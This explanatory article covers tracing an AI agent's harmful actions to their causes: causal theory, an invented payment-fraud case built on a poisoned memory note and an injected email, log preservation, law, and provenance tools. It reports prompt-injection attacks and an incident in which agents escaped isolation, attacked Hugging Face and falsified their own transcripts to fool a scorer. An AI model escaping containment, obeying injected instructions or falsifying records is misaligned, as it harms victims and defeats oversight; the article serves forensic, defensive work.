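# Tracing an AI agent's harmful action to the inputs and reasoning that led to it

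## What it means to trace an agent's action to its context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools in repeated steps. The tools may include a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, so an agent's errors can cost money or expose private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how security testers put malicious instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user's knowledge. After such an incident, investigators, insurers and sometimes courts want to know what led the agent to act. It might have been an email, a web page, a tool's output, an instruction or a step in the agent's own reasoning.

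Attribution means identifying which parts of the agent's input contributed to the harmful action, and how much. The phrase "led the agent to act" can refer to several different claims, and evidence that proves one may not settle the others.

### How an agent run works

An agent run is a loop. At each step the model receives its context, which is all the text it has to work from when it produces the next step. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step t as the task plus all earlier actions and observations:

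Hₜ = (T, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

T is the task, each A is an action the agent took, and each O is what a tool returned. For most working agents, T has to include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, and any notes the software loads from memory.

The model produces its next action, Aₜ, from this context. The action may contain reasoning text, called the chain of thought, and usually contains one or more tool calls. A tool call specifies a tool and its arguments, for example a payment function with an amount and an account number. Ordinary software carries out the call, the output joins the context as Oₜ, and the next step begins. The run stops when the model produces an action with no tool call. The model's own words also go back into the context, so a mistaken statement at one step becomes input to all later steps.

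Each action an agent takes depends partly on chance. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model generates text. A neural network converts the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. Given the same context, an agent can therefore make a payment on one run and ask the user a question on another.

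### An invented case

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay approved supplier invoices. The agent's standing instructions let it pay up to €50,000 without human approval, provided someone has confirmed any change to the supplier's bank details. At step 1 the agent loads a memory note, saved during an earlier run, with a new account number for one supplier. At step 6 it reads an email, apparently from that supplier, with the same number. The account belongs to a fraudster. At step 14 the agent states in its reasoning that the change of account is confirmed, although no earlier step contains a check with the supplier. At step 17 the agent pays €48,000 into the account. That payment is the target action, the step whose origin is under investigation.

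An investigator could start by asking where the account number came from. In this run, it came from the memory note and then again from the email. The investigator could also ask which rule allowed the payment. That rule is in the standing instructions, which contain no account number. A third question is what would have prevented the payment. The answers, such as a phone call to the supplier or a payment tool that rejects unfamiliar accounts, appear nowhere in the context.

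Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, built a benchmark for this problem, with 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in a tool call, the spread of an earlier failure and the source of unsafe behaviour. In one test they kept the run and the action fixed and changed only the question. They scored their tool by how high it ranked the correct source, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The average was 0.671 when the tool received the intended question and 0.355 when it received a question about another aspect of the same action. Scored against the correct source for that other question, the same rankings averaged 0.695, so the tool was mostly giving reasonable answers to the question it had received. Even when the question is fixed, more than one source can be plausible,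 and human reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's items for this reason.

The choice of question also affects which step is identified as responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. In the invented case, step 17 may only carry out a decision made at step 14. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared two rules on a simulated chain of four steps. The first rule selects the last point at which a fresh decision would still change the outcome, and it picked the final tool call in all 60 trials. The second selects the step whose own action made the most difference, and it picked the earlier retrieval of information in 52 of the 60. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, which seems right, so a report that names "the step responsible" is of little use unless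 it also states the rule.

The agent's reason for making a payment also differs from its reason for paying this account. The company had asked it to pay the invoice, so the payment itself served the user's request. The false texts changed only an argument of the tool call. He et al. distinguish such attacks from those that make an agent use a tool the task never needed. Both can arise through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads.

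### But-for causes

Causal claims usually start from the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases (civil claims for harm).

Suppose that in a deterministic system, where the same input always produces the same output, a variable X had the value x and an outcome occurred. Then X = x is a but-for cause of the outcome if setting X to some other value x′, and letting everything that depends on X change accordingly, would have prevented the outcome.

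To choose the alternative value x′, an investigator could delete the email at step 6 or replace it with one containing the supplier's genuine account number, and the agent could behave differently in each case. A finding that the email was a but-for cause is therefore incomplete until it includes which alternative the investigator used.

Agents draw their actions at random, so the test has to become a comparison of two probabilities. Shah treats the run as a causal model, changes one part of it, and runs the agent forward many times to see how often the bad outcome occurs. For a passage X in the context, the effect is:

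effect of X = P(target action, given the context with X) − P(target action, given the context without X)

If an agent takes a harmful action in 60 of 100 runs with a passage present, and in 30 of 100 runs without it, the effect of the passage is 0.3.

### When either source would have been enough

In a deterministic version of the invented case, the agent pays the false account whenever the number appears in the note, the email or both. If an investigator deletes only one of the two texts, the agent still finds the number in the other and makes the payment. Neither text is therefore a but-for cause, although the fraudster got the money because of them. An investigator who removed one passage at a time could wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the payment.

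Philosophers and lawyers have long known this problem. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so under the but-for test, neither is a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition. A factor can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning some altered setting of the other factors. The definition has three conditions:

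- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some permitted contingency, changing the factor changes the outcome.
- The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire if dropping the match is.

The contingency for the email is that the note is absent. The agent then pays if the email is there and does not pay if it isn't, so the email is a cause. The note is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

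The word "permitted" matters because allowing any contingency would produce too many causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If we could suppose that Suzy never threw, Billy's throw would count as a cause, which is wrong because the bottle was already broken when his rock arrived. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes Billy's throw, provided that the model has a variable for whose rock actually hit. Halpern draws the general lesson that evidence for one potential cause over another must include a variable whose value depends on which one produced the outcome.

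This is a problem for the payment case. The agent may have copied the number from the email without using the note, in which case the note is like Billy's rock. But the email and the note contain the same number, so the payment call at step 17 would look the same whether or not the agent used the note.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the rule on contingencies. An analyst may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Because the note was present, the analyst can't suppose it was absent when testing whether the email alone was a cause. The note and the email together are then the cause, and each alone is only part of it. This distinguishes the situation from one in which the agent needed both texts before it would pay, where each text is a cause by itself.

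Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a measure of degree on top of the original definition. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k+1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win no switch is necessary and each winning vote has degree 1. In the deterministic payment case, one change (removing the other copy) makes either text decisive. So k = 1, and the note and the email each get 1/2. A third copy of the number would bring all three down to 1/3.

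The result depends heavily on how the agent behaves. Suppose it would have paid only because two sources agreed, and "confirmed" at step 14 refers to that agreement. Removing either text would then have stopped the payment, so each text would have degree 1. Finding out which version is true requires testing the agent, because the two texts alone don't show it.

These degrees are not shares of the loss. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply the measure to commands passed between AI agents and robots, and they point out that the degrees need not add up to one. Those of the eleven voters above add up to 11/6. A degree of 1/2 for the email does not assign €24,000 to whoever failed to filter it. Halpern himself calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives, including 1/2ᵏ, which would leave the payment case at 1/2 but cut each voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/32.

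### Source, influence and cause

With these definitions in place, it is possible to pull apart three statements about a piece of text that are easy to run together.

A good record can often establish that a text was the source of some information by matching values across steps. This does not show that the text made any difference. The email contained the false account number, but the agent already had that number from the note. A reminder that the invoice was overdue could make a hasty payment more likely, even though it would contain no account number. Liu and colleagues note that the traces in their benchmark describe evidence in the visible history, and do not establish what happened inside the model or who is responsible.

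The claim that a text raised the chance of an action is about the difference between the probability of the action with the text and without it. It describes how the agent tends to behave across many runs.

**"This text caused the action on this occasion"** is a claim about the one run that did the damage, and the probabilities alone may not settle it. The agent described earlier acts in 60 runs out of 100 with the passage and in 30 out of 100 without it. Each run with the passage can be paired with an imagined twin that has the same random draws but lacks the passage. If the 30 twins that act are all paired with runs that also act, the passage was necessary in only 30 of the 60 harmful runs. If they are all paired with runs that don't act, the passage stopped the agent from acting in those 30 runs and was necessary in all 60 harmful ones. The measured rates are the same in both cases, so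 the chance that the passage was necessary in a given harmful run could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) states that, in general, no amount of interventional data can identify a counterfactual. Rerunning a model after a change is an intervention, and it produces new samples unrelated to the original run. The counterfactual is what would have happened in that original run if the change had been made.

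Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues from there, it may change the subject. It might also have done so after "blue", so the new continuation shows little about the effect of the edit. An investigator who wants to know what the model would have written after "purple" on that occasion needs the sampler to behave exactly as it did the first time. Chatzi and colleagues' method is to save the state of the random number generator at each token and fix a precise rule for how random numbers select tokens. The rule is an assumption that affects the result, because two samplers with identical probabilities can still give different counterfactual answers. An investigator with only a transcript, the stored record of the run, has neither the saved state nor the rule.

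Saving the randomness doesn't make the answer fully reliable either. In Mahale's simulated chain, the retrieval step affected the outcome both directly and through a later tool call. In about one run in ten, the tool call reversed what the retrieval had supplied, so the two effects cancelled and the measured total effect was exactly zero, even though the direct effect was 0.25. A zero from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a step did nothing.

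### Causes outside the context

All three claims concern text that the model received, but many causes lie elsewhere. Halpern notes that only the variables an analyst includes in a causal model can turn out to be causes. For example, a causal model of a forest fire that has no variable for oxygen can't identify oxygen as a cause. Similarly, an investigator who varies only the emails and notes treats the AI model's training, its permissions and the surrounding software as fixed, and so can't find a cause among them.

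Ezell and colleagues sort the factors behind agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision or execution during the run. Their "contextual" category differs from "context" as defined above because it includes the tools themselves and leaves out the standing instructions. Their examples include an agent with more tool access than its task needs, and scaffolding that prevents a coding agent from seeing all the error messages.

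In the invented case, the company gave an agent that reads outside email the power to pay €48,000 with no second approval. The memory system stored an account number that nobody had checked. The model's training may have left it too ready to write "confirmed". A configuration error, such as a supplier check that the software never ran, could also matter. Any of these could be a but-for cause of the loss alongside the email, and a few would be much easier to fix than the email.

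The table matches the main methods of investigation to the claims they address.

| Method | Claim it addresses | Use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Following the log | This text was the source of the information | Finds the false number in the note and the email |
| Resampling: running the agent again many times from a chosen step | The outcome was still open, or already likely, at this step | Compares the chance of payment before and after step 14 |
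| Ablation: removing or replacing part of the context | This text raised the chance of the action | Tests the agent without the note, without the email and without both |
| Replay with the original random draws | This text caused the action on this occasion, given a rule for the sampler | Asks whether this run would still have ended in payment |
| Attention weights and gradients, which are measurements inside a model | None of the three directly; they suggest passages to test | Ranks the note and the email among the other passages |
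| Reading the chain of thought | None of the three alone; it shows the reasons the model wrote down | Finds the word "confirmed" at step 14 |
| Rerunning with other permissions, software or another model | A factor outside the context contributed | Tests a lower payment limit or a working supplier check |

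## Securing the record of what the agent saw and did

None of these methods works unless someone has kept records. The public advisories on the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described what happened but left out the details that would show why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues could therefore only suggest that Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the email the agent took in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

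### What to preserve

Ezell and colleagues divide the necessary information into activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools. In practice, this means roughly the following list.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model at each step | It is the context the model worked from, and the starting point for every rerun |
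| Tool calls, and the raw data each tool returned | They show where a value came from and whether software changed it on the way to the model |
| Model version and sampling settings | Without them nobody can rerun the same model under the same conditions |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the version of the scaffolding | They contain the rules the agent was working under |
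| Memory, with the date and origin of each note | It links this run to the earlier run that wrote the note |
| Permissions and credentials | They show what the agent could do, and what a narrower grant would have blocked |
| Raw reasoning | It may contain the step at which the agent committed itself |
| Network, server or bank records kept by someone else | They give a check on the agent's own log |

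The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens, and the seed, the number that starts its random number generator. Even with the same temperature and seed, a rerun may differ from the original.

Scaffolding assembles each request to the model from templates, instructions, memory notes and tool results, and it may filter or reorder them. A log of these parts doesn't show the exact text the model received, so the company has to save the finished request. Ezell and colleagues recommend also recording the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, parsing code and any second model that checks the first one's work.

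Some model providers give customers only a summary of a model's raw reasoning and keep the original, so a company that runs an agent may have no copy of the original to preserve.

Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. In the invented case, that would include the supplier's entry in the payment system just before step 17. If the entry still had the genuine account number, a simple comparison would have shown that the account the agent was about to pay didn't match the company's own records.

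Much of this material is confidential. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should contain redacted logs and the exact model version, while the developer and the company deploying the agent keep the complete logs for investigators who ask.

### When a complete transcript misleads

A transcript can contain every step of a run and still mislead readers about what the model had to work from. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around a long-running agent may replace older steps with a summary, a process called context compaction. The stored transcript may keep the original steps while the model continues from the summary.

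Suppose we change the invented case so that the software compacts the context after step 12. The summary contains the false account number and the line "new bank details received from supplier and matched to our records". At step 14 the agent writes that the change is confirmed. By then, the fraudster's email from step 6 is no longer in the context. The word "matched", which the summary introduced, may have persuaded the agent more than anything the fraudster wrote. Someone reading the full transcript would still see the email and look there for what persuaded the agent.

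The same mistake can spoil an experiment. If an investigator deletes the email from the full transcript and reruns the agent from step 14, the rerun tests an input that the model never received. Deleting the email but leaving the summary in place removes only one copy of the false number. The record therefore needs each summary, the step at which it replaced the original text, and the model call that wrote it, because that call had its own input and could have introduced an error.

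Truncation can also make the log differ from what the model saw. Some software shortens a long web page before passing it to the model, and some drops the oldest messages when the context is full. If the log has the whole page, an investigator may find a hidden instruction in a part the model never saw. The logging system may also shorten its own entries to save space and lose a passage that the model did see.

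### Records that expire

Companies often keep logs only briefly. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period, given the cost and the privacy risk, but want companies to extend it when an investigation looks necessary. They also want companies to keep logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account.

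The retention period starts when a log is written, so the log may be deleted before any harm occurs. In the invented case, the memory note dates from an earlier run. If that run was seven weeks before the payment and logs are kept for 30 days, the evidence of how the false number got into memory was gone before the company lost any money. An investigator can still save what remains by suspending automatic deletion, copying the memory store before another run overwrites it, and asking the model provider to do the same.

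Investigators can also lose access to the model itself, because providers withdraw old versions and sometimes put a new version behind an unchanged name. Resampling or ablation on a successor shows how the successor behaves, which is at best a hint about the model that took the action. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set up secure programmes through which investigators can use the same model version in the same software environment, at least after severe incidents.

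### Showing that nobody changed the log afterwards

A company that may have to pay for a loss has a motive to alter its logs. Tamper-evident logging lets an outsider detect such changes. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

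In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Here is a chain of three entries from the invented case, with made-up fingerprints much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what happens if someone later replaces the false account number in entry 1 with the genuine one and recalculates.

| Entry | Content | Original fingerprint | After the change |
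|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 6: the agent reads an email with the new account number | 9c2e | 51b0 |
| 2 | Step 14: the agent writes that the change is confirmed | 07fa | e83d |
| 3 | Step 17: the agent pays €48,000 | b64d | 2a19 |

The altered entry 1 no longer matches its fingerprint, 9c2e. If the forger replaces 9c2e with 51b0, entry 2 stops matching its own fingerprint, which was computed partly from 9c2e. If the forger then replaces entry 2's fingerprint too, entry 3 stops matching for the same reason.

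Someone who controls the whole log can make all three repairs and produce a consistent chain. Keeping a copy of the last fingerprint somewhere else, perhaps with an auditor, makes the forgery detectable. Here the auditor's copy is b64d, but the forged chain ends in 2a19. The outside copy also exposes deletions at the end of the log. Without it, anyone could remove entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two entries with no payment in it.

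The logging service can also sign each entry with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid entry, and it can write the entries to storage that the agent has no permission to change. The first measure fails if the agent gets the key, and the second if it gets write access to the storage.

A matching chain proves that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the last fingerprint, but not that they were true. The chain would preserve the agent's unfounded "confirmed" at step 14 exactly as well as it preserves the amount of the payment. It can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was already false when it reached the logging service. It also doesn't settle whether a court would accept the log as authentic.

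### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 tested how well such records hold up. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and in over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

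The investigators first had to find out how much of the record they had. OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

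For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to an agent in the set. This is a good method that other investigators could use wherever agents leave traces in two places. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the test could not detect activity missing from both.

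The larger set changed both the coverage and the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

#### Gaps and missing times

Even the larger set captured only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts stopped early. In others, the computing environment had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent steps from the transcript and from the agent's memory. After one such reset, an agent reasoned about messages on the board that it did not remember writing. The investigators knew about those missing steps because the board, a separate record, still had the messages.

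The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within its time and computing limits, so the investigators estimated them by interpolating between moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a server's reply. When they hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster together, so this test mostly covered stretches where times were easier to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two agents' actions, and with it the conclusion about which one influenced the other. Logging a time with each action would have avoided the problem.

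#### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those evaluated, showed a tool call or result that differed from what had really happened. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. As far as the investigators could see, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. The true number of affected transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 96, because the AI classifiers used for the search missed several cases. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary business agents, since these agents were working on hacking tasks with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The cases do show that an agent can corrupt the record of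 its own run while the run is in progress.

A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the logging system received them. Detecting false entries requires a record the agent does not control, such as the server log of the system it was contacting. The investigators had one check of this kind. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matched the transcripts.

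Storing the transcripts separately seems to have protected them. Agents often edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a different mechanism, so these changes didn't affect them. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript. They were a little less sure about the message board. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but an earlier copy would have removed the doubt.

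#### AI systems as analysts

There were over a thousand transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens, and the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

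The analysts' work was poor in places. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

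GPT-5.6 Sol also arguably had a conflict of interest, since it was one of the models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no lying by their analysts but are not confident they would have detected it. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute. The findings based on counting and tracing messages seem more reliable than those about the agents' motives, which depend more on the analysts' judgement. Using models from another developer as a second set of analysts would have been an obvious improvement.

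### Who sets the terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the high-level scope and terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

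The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research system behind about 95% of the agents. This was the worst restriction for tracing causes. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. There may be good security reasons for that, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could remove a message from an agent's context and see whether the agent still joined the attack. The investigators could report the reasons that agents wrote down, but they couldn't test those reasons on the model.

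Critics objected to most of these terms. They thought the team was too small, the date range too narrow, and the reliance on a model that had taken part in the incident unacceptable. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite the same people back. One wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official aviation accident investigators, with a law to compel companies that refuse.

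Wijk and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the free computing credits, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report points it out. They credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice to fix gaps in the data that they had complained about. Their openness about the limits makes the findings easier to trust, but it doesn't answer the objection about future access, which would apply to any investigator who depends on a company's goodwill.

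About a month before the report came out, METR published its own list of what investigators need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list says investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation on those terms could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the team got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but it could not run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope.

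The company in the invented case, by contrast, has its own logs of the agent's run, but the model belongs to a provider with no obvious reason to let the company examine it. A court order may be the only way to get more than the logs.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, and most of these rules do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The table gives the current dates, along with California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

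| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Same dates |
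| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers must do the same with the logs under their control | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

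The dates for high-risk systems come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list it among the exceptions to the Act's general starting date, so that date should apply. But the rules that define which systems count as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, and until then it is hard to see which providers would have to report anything under Article 73.

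Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is one of the few legal provisions that address the risk of a quick repair destroying evidence.

The logging duties are of limited use. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but for most systems it does not list what they must contain, so a company could plausibly comply without saving the exact text sent to the model. Annex III also does not list paying supplier invoices among its uses, so the company in the invented case would probably have no duty under these articles to keep any logs, even after 2027.

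SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it contains no general duty to preserve agent transcripts. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and that OpenAI announced five days later that its own agents were responsible. They regard the case as evidence that the rules on sharing information need to be stronger.

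*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar view. It notes that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, the companies attacked, government testers and the developers' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

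Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The data requirement would do the most for tracing, because a duty to keep logs for six months is of little help if the logs never contained what the model read.

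## Following an action back through the log

With an intact log, an investigator can learn a good deal without running the agent again. The usual tool is a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of data came from and what used it. Security researchers built such graphs to reconstruct break-ins on ordinary computers well before anyone had to investigate an AI agent. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites three of these systems, SLEUTH, NoDoze and UNICORN, which date from 2017 to 2020.

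### Building a provenance graph

In a provenance graph of an agent's run, the nodes are data objects, such as emails, files and database records. The edges are the tool calls that lead from one object to another. The investigator starts at the target action and walks backward:

1. List the arguments of the target action.
2. For each argument, find earlier records that contain the same value.
3. Find the tool call that brought each of those records into the run, and see what that call depended on.
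4. Repeat until no earlier record contains the value.

In the invented case, the walk starts from the payment at step 17.

| Argument of the payment | Earlier records with the same value | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The invoice | The company's own task |
| €48,000 | The invoice | The company's own task |
| Account number | The email read at step 6 and the memory note loaded at step 1 | An outside sender, and an earlier run of the agent |

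The arguments of a single call come from different sources, which is one reason Liu and colleagues' tool takes the investigator's question as part of its input.

Matching on a common value, such as "1" or today's date, links unrelated steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), a tool for finding the faulty step in a log, keeps only numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases that appear in no more than about a quarter of the log's records. It also ignores values that were already in the task description. An account number easily passes this filter. Matching can also miss real links when a step paraphrases its input. A summary saying "new bank details received", for example, shares no distinctive string with the email it summarises.

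The graph also makes gaps easy to see. Tracing back from the word "confirmed" at step 14 leads to no phone call, supplier reply or database check. If the log is complete, the agent had no basis for what it wrote. This may be the most useful finding in the case, and it requires no experiment.

But the graph can't show whether the note or the email, if either, led the agent to pay. It has an edge from each of them to the payment, and it would have the same two edges if the agent had completely ignored one of the texts.

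### Attacks that leave no data trail

Value matching works much worse on injected instructions, because an instruction can cause a tool call without supplying any of the call's data. Yao and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. A hidden instruction on the release page leads the agent, between steps of the legitimate task, to register the attacker's access key, fetch the user's emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its own working memory. The calls that fetch the emails and clear the memory take no arguments, so there is nothing to match, and a graph based only on data doesn't connect them to the web page or to each other.

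AgentTracer, published in October 2026, tries to follow decisions as well as data. It works in four stages.

The investigator supplies the suspicious action. AgentTracer finds the matching tool call and keeps the part of the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request. If several calls match, it starts with the latest and tries earlier ones only if it can't reconstruct an attack from it. It also discards failed tool calls and the reasoning behind them.

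To build an execution graph, AgentTracer uses a language model to extract from each reasoning record the objects the agent relied on, the operation it intended and the result it expected. It then pairs each of these decisions with a successful tool call. If the agent's reasoning mentions the release page just before the agent registers the key, the graph connects the page to the registration call even though the two share no data.

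AgentTracer compares an agent's calls with what the user authorised. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted steps and fills in the details from a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation. In one example, the user wants the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The request doesn't mention finding and opening the file, but the knowledge base permits both as necessary preparation. Sending the file itself, or sending the summary to anyone else, would break the user's limits. AgentTracer checks each call's action, target and constraints, and marks the call as misaligned if it fits none of the permitted steps.

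AgentTracer starts at the suspicious action and follows only misaligned calls backward. If the path ends at outside content, such as a web page or an email, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of the injection and the log line where it entered the agent's context as the injection point. If the path ends anywhere else, AgentTracer does not diagnose an injection, since the agent may have misunderstood its task.

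The invented case would be hard for this method to handle. The company did ask for the invoice to be paid, so the action is authorised, and only the account number and the missing confirmation are wrong. AgentTracer lets a document named by the user supply missing details. If a user writes "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may provide the payee and the amount. If the company's request had referred the agent to the supplier's email for payment details, AgentTracer might have treated the false account as authorised. The rule about confirming changes would catch it, but that rule is in the agent's standing instructions, and AgentTracer works from the user's request and its general knowledge base. An investigator would probably have to add the rule by hand.

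#### How well AgentTracer works

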